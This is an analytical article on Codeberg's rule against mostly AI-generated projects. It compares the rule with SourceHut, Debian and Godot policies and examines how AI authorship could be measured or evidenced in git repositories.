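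False accusations are also harder to answer when all AI use is banned. An accused owner at Codeberg would only have to show that people wrote at least half of the code, perhaps by producing old drafts. At SourceHut, the owner would have to show that no LLM has helped with any of it since September, which is close to impossible. SourceHut promises to act against users who shame or harass people for having used AI. This should discourage some hostile accusations, but it does not protect an owner from a civil but mistaken report.

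SourceHut does not legally need proof to disable an account, because even before the new rule its terms allowed it to do so without notice and for any reason. According to DeVault, by October 2022 it had banned only two users, not counting spammers and people who abused the service for cryptocurrency mining.

SourceHut does not appear to have reported any suspensions or exceptions under the AI rule since September. On 13 November its home page still featured the August announcement. Most users may have complied or left, but SourceHut isn't looking for covert use, so it would probably see few cases even if many people were ignoring the rule.

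## The critics' position: a clear line, or limits on resources

Critics of Codeberg's clause accept that some AI-generated projects burden their host, but they object to a rule that depends on who wrote the code. Ronacher would probably prefer a total ban like SourceHut's, because it would at least be clear. Several critics would have accepted limits on storage and CI/CD.

### Ronacher's case for predictable rules

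Ronacher criticises Codeberg but would like it to succeed. In *Before GitHub* (2026), he describes hosting his free software on SourceForge, his own server and Bitbucket before moving all of it to GitHub. He now wants GitHub to face real competition, preferably from associations rather than another large company, and Codeberg matters more to him because it is European.

Ronacher, who can't say what percentage of his own recent projects is AI-generated, calls the clause vague and expects it to be hard to enforce. It is least clear for people who use AI for part of their work, such as someone who plans a change, lets an agent draft it and then rewrites a third of the result. These are presumably the people Ronacher means when he predicts that "the center will leave".

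There is only a little evidence of this so far. The Helium web browser project removed its repositories from Codeberg in August, as Sudhanshu K reported in *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* (2026). But these were only mirrors, so leaving probably disrupted the project very little, and the cryptocurrency ban may have mattered as much as the AI clause.

Ronacher also suggests that if Codeberg objects only to spam and excessive resource use, it should write rules about those. He isn't hoping for a total ban. He thinks that LLMs, used well, can take power away from large corporations, and he wishes Codeberg would host software that people write with them. A total ban would presumably exclude some of his own projects, but he would know that before moving them.

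Ronacher needs a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral, but not necessarily democratic, and he thinks a democratic host without a clear constitution can be worse at this than a corporation. One remedy would be to put the hosting criteria into Codeberg's bylaws, which are harder to change. That would protect users from narrow majorities, but the AI amendment had enough support that it might well have passed anyway.

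### Software with one author

The clause affects none of マリウス's hand-written projects. マリウス objects to Codeberg's remark that many vibe coders don't realise they have no community around them, replying that most free software has no such community either. A typical project has one developer and some users who request features or report bugs but rarely contribute anything else. マリウス has published small tools for decades, and none of them ever had a community in Codeberg's sense. In マリウス's view, a personal project needs a working build, ideally a licence and perhaps a page of instructions, but not a group of contributors.

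マリウス also thinks Codeberg is in a poor position to lecture solo developers, because Forgejo began as a copy of Gitea and inherited contributors Gitea had attracted over about six years. This history has no bearing on which projects Codeberg should host, though it may make the lecture irritating.

マリウス is probably right about free software in general but partly misses Codeberg's complaint. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues criticise vibe coders for using resources as if they had a community. They describe projects that test heavily, publish large releases often, and sometimes seem to support more platforms than they have users. A photo-renaming script with one author and no tests uses almost none of Codeberg's resources, and Codeberg will probably tolerate it even if an LLM wrote it.

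Still, the informal guidelines favour projects with an active community. If two owners rely equally on Claude Code, the one with many active contributors is safer than the one who works alone. マリウス can fairly object that a program may be worth hosting even if nobody else helps maintain it.

### The charge of censorship

マリウス objects more to the cryptocurrency ban than to the AI clause, but worries that both divide free software into good and bad kinds, which マリウス considers closer to censorship than it might seem. Once a host bans a whole category, a legal, functional and useful program may still have to leave because it conflicts with the host's opinions. マリウス expects each ban to become a precedent for the next.

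Codeberg's two bans are weak evidence for this, because the proposals were three days apart and went to the same assembly. SourceHut fits the pattern better, because it banned cryptocurrency projects in 2022 and AI-assisted ones in 2026. But that is only two categories in four years, and any further ban at Codeberg would need another majority.

The developer Theo Browne made a similar charge in a video. He had moved to Codeberg only weeks before the vote, donated thousands of dollars and urged his viewers to follow. According to *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating*, a summary of the video, he argues that Codeberg now restricts what he may publish more than Apple's App Store does. Even if Codeberg's rules are stricter, Apple has far more control over what iPhone owners can install, while a project that leaves Codeberg can still reach anyone with a web browser.

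The obvious reply to both critics is that an association funded by donations may choose what it hosts. Ronacher agrees that Codeberg is within its rights but adds that a vote doesn't make the decision a good one. The clause did not surprise the developer Lalit Maganti, who writes in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement* (2026) that Codeberg has always presented itself as a mission-driven alternative to GitHub, not as neutral infrastructure. It has also never judged software only by whether it is legal, functional and useful. Codeberg would refuse a proprietary photo editor because of its licence, even if the editor were all three.

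マリウス could answer that the licence requirement makes Codeberg a host for free software, whereas the clause excludes some programs that have a free licence. This difference is real, and it means Codeberg has narrowed its mission. But "censorship" is too strong a word, because developers can publish excluded programs elsewhere.

Free software projects face a similar question when strangers send them AI-written code. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports such projects, published recommendations on LLM use that drew angry replies from people who wanted a firmer stance. Bradley Kuhn, who helped draft the recommendations, answered that they affirm freedom of association. A project may reject AI-generated contributions, even with an automatic reply, but should do so kindly and not shun the contributors. A host can also turn away a program without condemning its author, though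 Kuhn was not discussing hosts.

### Moving to another host

Anyone who dislikes Codeberg's rules can run their own Forgejo site. SourceHut recommends the same to projects affected by its own ban, and suggests that projects that support AI use may also like GitHub. マリウス is looking into setting up a public Git server.

Maganti has run a private forge for years and finds it works well for personal projects, but would not use it for anything that needs help from strangers. Strangers are less likely to come across a project there, and to report even a small bug they would have to create another account and learn how that forge works. Maganti thinks most wouldn't bother. Forgejo's developers are working on a way to connect separate forges, but Maganti describes it as experimental and not yet practical.

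This weakens マリウス's complaint somewhat. If most projects have one author and never attract contributors, most owners lose little by moving. Projects that already have an active community would lose more, but Codeberg is unlikely to remove them. The clause is hardest on someone who has just published a mostly AI-written program and hopes to find other maintainers. Codeberg believes collaboration can start around even very small tools, but this owner may have to look for collaborators on a site with fewer visitors.

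### Declaring AI-generated code

マリウス would replace the ban with a declaration, a box that owners tick if their repository contains LLM-generated code. Codeberg would then move the repository to separate infrastructure with fewer resources, where it would have a quota and its owner might have to pay for what it used. The repository could also carry a notice that Codeberg is not responsible for the quality or correctness of the code, and the notice could add that Codeberg disapproves of LLMs. Codeberg would ban only owners it caught failing to declare, and those bans would be immediate and permanent.

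Suppose a developer has Codex write a weather app and declares that it is AI-generated. The app stays on Codeberg with a notice, 500 MB of storage and an hour of automated tests a month. If the developer wants to test it on twelve platforms every night, they pay for the extra machine time.

Owners would use the box to declare only whether the repository contains any AI-generated code, so they would not have to estimate a share. But a hand-written program with one AI-written test would end up in the same tier as a program that agents built overnight. The quota might never affect the hand-written program, but the notice would still appear on it. An owner who unknowingly accepted an AI-written patch would have made a false declaration, so Codeberg would have to limit the ban to deliberately false ones.

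マリウス says that honesty would cost nothing "at least at first", but a fee would change that. Suppose the fee is €60 a year and losing the account would cost an owner €500 in time and trouble. An owner who thinks only about money would then gain by lying if the chance of getting caught is below 12% a year (60/500). Most people are not this calculating, and Codeberg could charge only the heaviest users. Those users would save the most by lying, but they would also be the easiest to notice in the server statistics.

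Even without a fee, the notice could discourage projects from being honest about their LLM use. Browne thinks people hide it because of hostility like that in Codeberg's announcement. Some participants in the Conservancy's discussion said they would keep shunning people who use LLMs, and Kuhn had seen attacks on someone suspected of using them that would violate most codes of conduct. A notice expressing disapproval would make projects that declare their use easy targets, so Codeberg would do better to word it neutrally.

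マリウス's proposal may encourage more honesty than the clause for some projects but not for others. If moderators would otherwise remove a project, its owner has good reason to accept a fee and a notice. But Codeberg already tolerates many small AI-written experiments without a fee or a label. Their owners would be worse off under the proposal, and some might leave the box empty.

Codeberg would still have to prove that a declaration was false. It would need evidence of only some AI-written code, so one commit trailer naming Claude could be enough for it to start asking questions. An owner who removed such traces would be about as hard to catch as under the clause. Mistakes would also be more serious, because a wrongly accused owner would lose their whole account, not just one project.

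### Limiting resources without asking about AI

Ronacher suggests a rule against excessive resource use, which would not require authors to declare how they wrote their code. Codeberg could limit every project's storage and test time. Nightly tests on twelve platforms would then exceed the limit whether a person or Codex wrote the weather app. Codeberg would not have to investigate anyone, because its servers can measure what each project uses.

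Browne would have supported restrictions on this basis. He says he would even have donated more if Codeberg had opened its announcement by stating what share of its CI/CD capacity goes to AI-generated projects that have no users. Codeberg already has some of the necessary rules for CI/CD and storage. It would have to keep granting exceptions, because large community projects need more resources than a single developer does. That would take staff time, but probably less than running a separate tier with its own billing.

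However, limits on resources would not serve all of Codeberg's aims. マリウス treats infrastructure costs as Codeberg's actual problem "by their own account", but much of Codeberg's post is about collaboration and trust. An abandoned AI-written program that takes up 2 MB and runs no tests would fit within almost any quota. Thousands of them would be cheap to store, but Codeberg would still regard them as pollution of the free software commons.

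Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues complain that it is getting harder to tell projects that experienced developers maintain from those that an LLM generated without meaningful oversight. If owners used マリウス's notice honestly, visitors would know that a project contains AI-generated code, though not whether anyone had reviewed it. The clause instead gives owners who want to stay on Codeberg a reason to remove signs of AI use.

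Some developers support the clause even though they doubt that Codeberg can enforce it. In a video discussion, the programmer Casey Muratori and three others largely found Codeberg's reasons sound, according to the summary *Codeberg bans mostly-AI-generated projects*. Supporting the clause despite those doubts is sensible if it is mainly meant to tell people what Codeberg is for. From a storage limit, users would learn how much space they can use, but not that Codeberg would rather they worked on software with other people.

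## Whether "mostly" can be measured

A moderator could measure an agent's share of a project in lines or in commits, and there are at least three ways to count lines. A repository can be mostly AI-written by one measure and mostly hand-written by another.

### One repository, four answers

Suppose someone spends a year building a household budgeting program with Claude Code. The agent writes 12,000 lines and the owner writes 5,000. The owner later deletes 5,000 of the agent's lines and edits another 3,000, leaving 4,000 unchanged. The owner also deletes 1,000 of their own lines, so the program now has 11,000. Of its 160 commits, 40 contain the agent's work and 120 contain the owner's.

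| Measure | Agent | Total | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines first drafted | 12,000 | 17,000 | 71% |
| Surviving lines, by origin | 7,000 | 11,000 | 64% |
| Surviving lines, by last editor | 4,000 | 11,000 | 36% |
| Commits | 40 | 160 | 25% |

If "mostly" means more than half, the program breaks the clause when a moderator counts by who drafted each line or where the surviving lines originated, but complies when the moderator counts by who last edited each line or by commits.

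Counting drafted lines includes work that the owner threw away, so it penalises someone who asks an agent for three versions and keeps one. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. Only 59.4% of the agents' code was committed, and git has no record of the rest. If the budgeting program's owner had deleted those 5,000 lines before the first commit, git would show 7,000 agent lines out of 12,000, or 58% instead of 71%.

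Counting surviving lines by origin ignores deleted code but credits each line to whoever wrote it first, however much someone else has changed it since. Somebody has to decide how much editing makes a line new. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) followed lines through 120 repositories with a program that compared deleted lines with added ones. It generally treated two lines as versions of the same line if their similarity was at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gurov checked 40 pairs just above that threshold by hand and found that in 13 of them the old line had been deleted rather than rewritten. Most rewrites were well above the threshold, where the program did much better, but a project close to 50% could pass or fail depending on where such a threshold is set.

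The command `git blame` identifies the last editor by printing each line of a file next to the commit that last changed it. With the right options, it can follow lines that someone moved or copied and ignore changes in spacing. But as Gurov points out, any other edit makes a line count as new, even if it only renames a variable. The owner of the budgeting program could become the last editor of hundreds of lines by renaming "amt" to "amount". If the owner asks the agent to do this, the agent becomes the last editor, even of lines that the owner wrote. Such edits are common, as about a fifth of the new lines in Gurov's repositories were rewrites of earlier ones.

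In the example, the agent never edits the owner's lines, so the 64% and the 36% differ only because the owner edited 3,000 of the agent's lines, or 27% of the program. If the owner had edited only 550 of them, the agent's share by last editor would be 59%, and both counts would put the agent's share over half.

Counting commits gives a larger share to whoever makes smaller ones. The agent's commits in the example added 300 lines each on average, and *Agent or Human?* (2026) cites research showing that agent-assisted commits are generally larger than human ones. Programmers also often combine several commits into one before publishing them. If the owner did this with the agent's 40 commits, the agent's share would drop from 25% to less than 1% without any change to the code. Even a 25% share could be described very differently, since *Agentic Much?* (2026), which measures how widely projects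 on GitHub use coding agents, calls AI use "pervasive" once more than 20% of commits are AI-assisted. It counts only commits made after a project adopts an agent, so earlier hand-written commits do not lower the figure.

The two counts of surviving lines fit the clause best, because the clause is about what a project consists of now. They differ in how they treat lines that an agent drafted and a person edited, and the words "written by" don't make clear who wrote those. A moderator could therefore say only that an agent wrote between 36% and 64% of the budgeting program.

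### Tests, copied libraries and translations

A line count also depends on which files it includes, and agents can write a great many tests. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) describes Extractor, a tool of 21,000 lines with another 21,829 lines of tests, all written by Claude. Suppose that 3,500 of the agent's 7,000 surviving lines in the budgeting program are tests and the owner wrote no tests. Excluding tests would lower the agent's share by origin from 64% to 47%.

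Tests are code in the repository, so a literal reading of the clause includes them. But counting them would discourage someone who wrote a program by hand from having an agent write thorough tests for it, which seems strange.

Copied libraries usually have the opposite effect. If the owner copies a 6,000-line library into the repository, the agent's share by origin falls to 41%, though nobody on the project wrote it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) studied 854,139 lines that people and agents had added to 215 projects. Copied libraries and files generated by conventional tools made up 34.1% of the lines people added but under 4% of those from agents. Counting such files would therefore make many projects look more hand-written than they are. A moderator could leave out folders with names like "vendor", as Rahman and colleagues did in part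 of their analysis. Even then, one person's contribution in their data added more than 34,000 lines, enough to decide the result for most small projects.

Translation between programming languages is a harder case. Suppose someone writes 8,000 lines of Python by hand over two years and has an agent translate them into Rust in an afternoon. The agent drafted every line of the new version and was the last to edit it, so its share of the surviving lines is 100% by either count. Yet the owner worked out the program's structure and decided what it should do in each case. The clause, read literally, probably covers the Rust version, although Codeberg's informal guidelines might protect a project with that much history. Conversely, an owner who retypes a program written by an agent would look like the author of every line.

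### Why git cannot supply the figures

`git blame` takes each line's author from the commit. If Claude Code commits under the owner's name, the command shows that name beside all 11,000 lines of the budgeting program, and the agent's share appears to be zero. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) argues more generally that AI assistance weakens the usual assumption that a commit's author wrote the code, or even reviewed it in detail.

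A commit trailer naming the agent would help, but it labels the whole commit, and owners often correct an agent's draft before committing it. Rahman and colleagues describe an audit of 325 pull requests that a research dataset had attributed to coding agents. The agent had made the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, a person had done the work in 6.2%, and 21.8% were mixed. Treating all 325 as entirely the agent's work would therefore have been wrong for more than a quarter of them.

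Without better records, owners like Ronacher can only guess at a percentage.

### Logging authorship line by line

Some newer tools record who wrote each line as the code is written. Git AI, a git extension now part of OpenAI, runs after each of the agent's edits and marks the new lines as the agent's. If the owner edits a file between the agent's turns, the tool marks those lines as human. When the owner commits, it combines these marks into a git note, which is text attached to the commit without changing the commit message. The note lists which lines came from which agent session.

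Rearranging a project's history normally separates such notes from the code. Git AI copies or merges the notes when the programmer combines or moves commits. Its documentation lists a few gaps, including the command for renaming files.

*Agent Trace* (2026), from the company behind the Cursor code editor, is a draft standard for the same kind of record. It labels code as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and "mixed" covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. The budgeting program would come out as 36% AI, 27% mixed and 36% human. The description would be accurate, but no label reaches half, so Codeberg would still have to decide how to count the mixed lines.

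*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) describes a system that logs the origin of each changed byte, roughly each character, as programmers work. This record could be used to divide mixed lines by calculating what fraction of each came from AI. If the owner of the budgeting program had replaced a third of the text in each of the 3,000 edited lines, the agent's share of the program would be about 55%, assuming lines of similar length. The system counts autocomplete, chat and agents together as AI, as the clause does. But it depends on logging inside the programmers' tools, and Codeberg does not control what its users install.

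An honest owner could use these logs to answer a moderator's question well, but only about work done after installing the tool. The logs may also miss AI-generated code that reached the project another way. Git AI can't distinguish a function copied from a chat window from a manual edit, so it would presumably mark the function as human even though the clause covers it.

The logs are also voluntary. Owners who want to hide their use of agents can leave the tool off or not publish its notes, and nobody can reliably reconstruct the missing information. Git AI does not detect AI-written code afterwards, and *Agent or Human?* concludes that only disclosure identifies which commits an agent wrote. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) argues for a standard way of recording AI involvement in git commits. If agent makers adopted a standard and switched it on by default, many more owners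 would have figures to show, but owners could still remove the records.

### Godot's test: substantial pieces of code

Godot, a free program for making video games, announced a stricter policy in 2026 that doesn't use percentages. Godot already bans people from its GitHub repository for using autonomous agents or vibe coding, and will continue to. The new policy will also forbid contributors from generating "substantial pieces of code" with AI. They may use AI for menial jobs such as code completion or find-and-replace, but must disclose any use of AI to write code. A person must review and approve every contribution.

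This replaces a looser rule in Godot's *Pull request rules and guidelines*, which discouraged AI but prohibited only contributions "made entirely by AI". Read literally, that rule would have allowed a contribution with one human-written line in a thousand, although contributors also had to proofread and improve whatever the AI generated.

Godot's "substantial" is as vague as "mostly", but Godot explains its term better. The announcement says people must author all code and gives examples of the help it still allows, so a contributor can tell that a forty-line function from Claude Code is too much. Godot's reviewers also look at one contribution at a time and can ask its author about it. They don't need to know how much of the whole engine came from AI, and a contribution doesn't become acceptable because the rest of the project is hand-written.

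Codeberg could not easily copy Godot's policy, because it does not review changes to the projects it hosts. A ban on substantial pieces of AI-written code would also be much stricter than the clause. The budgeting program would have broken such a ban as soon as the agent drafted its first large feature. To ban vibe coding, Codeberg's moderators would have to find out whether an owner had read the code. Godot's reviewers can at least ask a contributor to explain a change, and Godot wants contributors who can take responsibility for their code and fix it.

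### Debian's test: understanding and responsibility

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, voted on AI use from 15 to 28 August 2026. The ballot in its *General Resolution* (2026) had eight options, from a ban on all AI-assisted contributions to acceptance with conditions, plus "none of the above". Voters ranked the options, and Debian compared each pair to see which one more voters preferred.

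Option 5, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", won, beating every other option in the tally of 425 votes (Debian, 2026). Its closest contest was against Option 2, which it beat by 203 votes to 148. To pass, the complete ban needed at least three voters to prefer it to "none of the above" for every one who preferred "none of the above", but 144 preferred the ban and 257 preferred "none of the above".

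The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Under it, contributors should understand, review and test AI output, and modify it where appropriate, before including it in Debian. They are as responsible for its quality and legal status as for anything else they submit. They should not pass confidential information to outside AI services without permission, and should discuss large automated changes with the project beforehand. The text encourages them to disclose AI assistance but does not require it.

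Two of the losing options show how hard it is to avoid questions of degree. Option 2 asked for disclosure when AI had generated or substantially assisted "a significant portion" of a contribution. This wording does not settle how much is significant, though a contributor who is unsure can disclose anyway. Option 4 acknowledged that people may use autocomplete without realising that it uses an AI model, and trusted them to judge when to mention it. Option 7 instead drew the line by type of use. It would have barred AI output from contributions but let people use AI for research, analysis and criticism, much as SourceHut does. It lost to Option 5 by 139 votes to 251.

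Under the winning option, the budgeting program would be judged by whether its owner understood and tested the code, including the 4,000 lines they never changed, and not by any of the four percentages. An agent-written program whose owner had studied every line would meet Debian's standard but break Codeberg's clause. The clause would still allow a program in which an agent wrote 30% of the code and nobody read that part, though this would fall short of Debian's standard.

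The Debian test is no easier to verify from the code alone. As Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* notes, a reviewer still has only the proposed change and can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. But the reviewer can ask the contributor why a function works as it does, and a poor answer is useful evidence that they don't understand it. A Codeberg moderator would learn very little from a good answer about who wrote the function. The Debian vote covers contributions to Debian itself, where somebody is responsible for each package, but a forge that hosts hundreds of thousands of repositories can't routinely question their owners.

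### Where "mostly" still works

"Mostly" is clear enough when an agent wrote nearly everything and the owner changed little. Leith reports that no person wrote any of Extractor's code or tests, or made any of its 210 commits, so its AI share is 100% on every measure. The user contributed 678 instructions to Claude. A hand-written program with a few functions from Codex is just as clearly not mostly AI-generated.

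Many individual sessions are this one-sided. Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code in 41.1% of sessions and none of it in 25.0%. The other 33.9% fell in between. The share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. If that continues, more new projects will be obvious cases.

But a repository is the result of many sessions, and an owner who alternates between working alone and handing everything to an agent ends up with a mix of human and AI code. Older projects also contain years of work from before agents existed. In August 2026, Leith examined the full history of the 205 repositories in the same dataset. In 57.1% of them, no commits counted as AI-authored, and the highest share in any of them was 55.6%. Measured by commits, hardly any of these projects was mostly AI-written,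 even though agents wrote 55.3% of the committed lines in the average session that Baumann and colleagues studied. The programmers in this dataset chose to publish their logs, so projects on Codeberg may well differ.

Codeberg could make "mostly" more workable by treating a project as mostly AI-written only if the agent's share is above half both by origin and by last editor. Copied libraries would be left out of both counts. Extractor would count as mostly AI-written under this test, but the budgeting program would not, because its owner reworked so much of the agent's code. Owners could still game the test with trivial edits, and the Rust translation would still count as the agent's work. However, owners would get the benefit of the doubt when reasonable ways of counting give different results. Codeberg's board could probably adopt the test without another vote, since it would only specify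 how to count and wouldn't change the members' wording.

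## What the records in a repository can prove

To count the lines an agent wrote, a moderator has to identify them. Unless the owner keeps line-by-line logs, the moderator has to work from traces such as commit labels and files of instructions for agents. These traces often prove that somebody used an AI tool but seldom show how much of the code it wrote. A repository without such traces could still be entirely AI-written.

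### The owner's own statements

The best evidence is an owner's statement that an agent wrote the project, such as Leith's about Extractor. Hardly anyone would make this claim falsely on a forge that bans such projects.

Most statements are less complete. *Open Slopware*, a volunteer list of free software with signs of AI use, quotes a description of version 2.18.0 of ntfy, a notification program. The description attributes 14,997 added lines to Cursor and Claude. That figure is unusually precise, but a moderator would still need to know how much other code ntfy contains.

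An AI policy is weaker evidence. The terminal program Ghostty has a policy that welcomes AI, but a moderator can't tell from it whether contributors have used AI. *Open Slopware* also includes the video player VLC because its lead developer advocates vibe coding on a podcast, but someone who vibe-codes weekend experiments may still write their main project by hand.

Statements also go out of date. An owner may have written "built with Claude" on the front page when the program had 500 lines, and then added 10,000 by hand. The moderator can ask the owner, and should probably ask which parts the agent wrote, because many owners can answer that even if they couldn't give a percentage.

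### Commit trailers

A trailer such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" is good evidence that Claude helped with a commit. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), catalogues the traces that agents leave on GitHub. To test such traces for *Agentic Much?*, two of the same researchers checked each of 399 commits that their program had labelled AI-assisted. They confirmed 370, rejected 8 and judged 19 borderline; the other 2 no longer existed.

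But the trailer covers the whole commit, whether Claude wrote 300 lines or corrected one. An owner who writes a function by hand and then asks the agent to commit it will probably get a trailer too, because the agent adds one when it writes the commit message.

Linux kernel developers, who use a similar tag, debated in July 2026 whether it should say just "LLM" instead of naming a specific model. Ryabitsev (2026) suggested adding what the LLM was used for, such as design, code generation or tests. A moderator could then ignore commits where the LLM only suggested a design. Another developer, Christian Brauner, quoted by Hellwig (2026), found the tag useless and preferred a paragraph in the commit message whenever a tool mattered significantly.

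A missing trailer often has an innocent explanation. Some agents never add one, and some people let the agent edit files but make the commits themselves. One developer on the kernel mailing list removes the trailers because they look like advertising.

Commit trailers are most useful when there are many of them. If 290 of the 300 commits in a three-month-old project name Claude, the project is very probably mostly AI-written, even if the owner corrected many of the drafts.

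### What Claude Code and Codex record by default

By default, Claude Code adds a line to commits and pull requests naming Claude as co-author, but users can turn this off, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2025. By May 2026, users could also change the wording, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*.

Codex has been much less visible in commit records. *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (Tietze, 2026) explains that Codex commits under the user's name by default, and shows how to make it use the name Codex instead. According to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, as of May 2026 Codex could add a co-author trailer only if the user had turned on a feature that was off by default, and the user could still disable the trailer. The Chinese version of that page from September lists neither the trailer nor the feature, so the current default is unclear. In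 *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer studying AI-assisted commits reported that the Codex commits in their data had no such marks.

In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues found about 2.7 million matches on GitHub for the e-mail address in Claude's trailers, but 305 for the Codex address they searched for. They also found about 2.1 million matches for branch names starting with "codex/", so Codex was widely used. A moderator who looked only for trailers would find many Claude Code projects but miss nearly all the Codex ones, although the clause names both tools.

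GitHub's cloud agent, Copilot, discloses its involvement most openly of the three. Its commits list it as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and since March 2026 they have also linked to a log of the session (GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*). These labels are part of the commits, so they normally remain when a project moves from GitHub to Codeberg.

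### Instruction files

Many owners keep a text file in the repository with instructions for agents, such as how to run the tests and which coding style to follow. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session. AGENTS.md was originally the equivalent for Codex, but dozens of agents now use it, so it no longer shows which tool the owner used.

An instruction file shows that somebody prepared the repository for an agent, but not that the agent wrote any of the code. More than 40% of the projects in which Robbes and colleagues found agent traces had none in their commits, and the researchers acknowledge that some of these projects may not be using an agent at all. The owner may have tried one briefly and given up, or may only use it to review code. Forum user TMP_NKcYUEoM7kXg4qYe points out that maintainers may also provide an AGENTS.md for other people who want to use agents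 on the code.

A moderator can learn more by opening the file and looking at its history. Some settings files list what an agent may do without asking, which suggests how closely the owner supervises it. An owner who has revised the instructions thirty times probably uses an agent regularly. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among projects with agent files, 34.6% of those started after August 2025 had changed the files in more than 20 commits, compared with 14.8% of older projects.

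The absence of these files proves little. According to Anthropic, installing Claude Code doesn't create a settings file, and when Claude Code later saves a user's personal settings for a project, it keeps the file containing them out of the user's commits. An owner could therefore build a whole program with Claude Code and leave no settings file in the repository, without trying to hide anything.

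### Branches and accounts

A branch is a separate line of changes that a programmer can later merge into the main version. Some agents name their branches after themselves, for example "codex/fix-login", and some work from their own accounts. Either sign is good evidence that an agent started the work or took part in it. *Agentic Much?* checked 398 pull requests that it had identified from branch names and similar signs, and found only one mistake.

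A person can continue working on a branch that an agent opened. *Agentic Much?* counts all commits by a pull request's author as AI-assisted if the pull request has an agent's label or branch name, so it may count some of that person's work as the agent's. If the owner combines the commits when merging, the person's work and the agent's become even harder to separate. This imprecision is acceptable in a study of 128,018 projects, but it could decide the outcome for a single project whose AI-generated share is close to half.

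Some agents only comment on other people's changes, and the clause does not restrict AI review. So the moderator has to check whether an agent's account made commits or just left comments.

### Age, size and pace of commits

Dates can help to clear an owner. An early run of *Agentic Much?* that included 2024 found very little use of agents that year, so code last changed before 2025 is unlikely to be an agent's work. If 60% of a program's lines are that old, a moderator can be fairly confident that agents did not write most of it. Owners of newer projects can't use this defence. Even old lines could have come from autocomplete or a chatbot, which the clause also covers, and autocomplete leaves practically no trace in a repository.

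Large commits are a poor sign of AI use. In the new projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, the median AI-assisted commit added 42 lines, compared with 29 for commits they classified as human. A quarter of the supposedly human commits added more than 116 lines. Someone who copies in a library, or publishes a program they have been writing privately for years, will also make very large commits.

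A sustained pace is more informative. One developer in the study created 110 repositories with agent traces in about seven months. Each had at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, for a total of at least 550,000 lines, or about 2,500 a day. Nobody writes that much by hand for seven months, but a programmer who uploaded fifteen years of old projects could appear to. The moderator should therefore check whether the code developed gradually on Codeberg or arrived nearly finished.

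### CI/CD and storage

The informal guidelines list heavy use of CI/CD or storage as a warning sign. Such use shows that a project is expensive to host, but it is weak evidence about who wrote the code. One person could hand-write an emulator for old game consoles and test it against 2,000 games every night. Release files also take up storage, and one command can build them for twenty platforms regardless of who wrote the code.

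Low use doesn't rule out AI authorship either, because Claude Code usually runs tests on the owner's computer. An agent could test a program hundreds of times without using Codeberg's CI/CD. Server statistics are more useful for choosing which projects to look at than for judging authorship.

### How common agent traces are

The two adoption studies show how much a search for traces can find. Both cover GitHub projects with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. They exclude copies of other projects. The researchers searched for instruction and settings files, agents' names in commits, and agents' branches and labels in pull requests. By February 2026 they had nearly 200 search rules covering 63 tools.

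| Data collected | Projects | Share with agent traces | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 128,018 established projects | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| April 2026 | 127,670 established projects | 26.5% | 32.9% |
| April 2026 | 12,794 projects started after August 2025 | 71.8% | 76.2% |

The higher estimate allows for some agent use that left no traces. About 73% of the new projects with agent files also had traces in their commits. Another 1,510 projects had traces only in their commits. If projects that used agents but have no agent files leave commit traces equally often, those 1,510 are about 73% of such projects, and the total would be about 2,060.

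Even this figure is probably too low. The median "human" commit added 10 lines in the established projects but 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues consider it implausible that people suddenly started writing so much more. They suspect that agents wrote many of these commits, but want further study before treating that explanation as confirmed. New projects might have larger commits anyway, because their developers are still adding the basic parts.

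Most of these projects would not necessarily break the clause. Among the new projects with agent files, the median share of visibly AI-assisted commits was close to 30%, and in the top quarter it was around 75% or more. So in more than a quarter of these projects, but fewer than half, most commits were visibly AI-assisted. Undetected agent use would raise that figure, but a commit counts as AI-assisted even if the agent wrote only a few lines.

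These figures do not measure how common such projects are on Codeberg. Its users may avoid AI more than GitHub's do, and the sample's requirement of 100 commits within a few months probably favours projects built with agents. Many of the new projects in the sample were tools for AI agents.

Researchers have also collected agents' pull requests directly. *Agentic Much?* reports that one such dataset, AIDev, shows a sharp increase in pull requests from Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Such datasets miss work that never went through a pull request, and a solo owner on Codeberg may never open one. The gap also affects Claude Code, whose normal workflow did not include pull requests until late September 2025, according to Robbes and colleagues.

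### Open Slopware

Volunteers already apply this kind of evidence to named projects. According to *Collaborative project to document AI-contaminated FOSS*, the creator of the original *Open Slopware* list removed it from Codeberg after harassment from LLM supporters. Other people continued the list from copies, at least one of which is also on Codeberg. The April 2026 version gives a reason for each entry, but some reasons have little to do with who wrote the code.

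| Reason for listing | Example | What it shows about the code |
|---|---|---|
| A commit naming Claude | egui, a library for user interfaces | An agent helped with that commit |
| An instruction file | Logseq, a note-taking program | Somebody prepared the repository for agents |
| A policy that allows LLMs | Mastodon, the social network software | Contributors may have used LLMs |
| AI code review | Uptime Kuma, a monitoring tool | Nothing about who wrote it |
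| An AI feature | Calibre, an e-book manager | Nothing about who wrote it |
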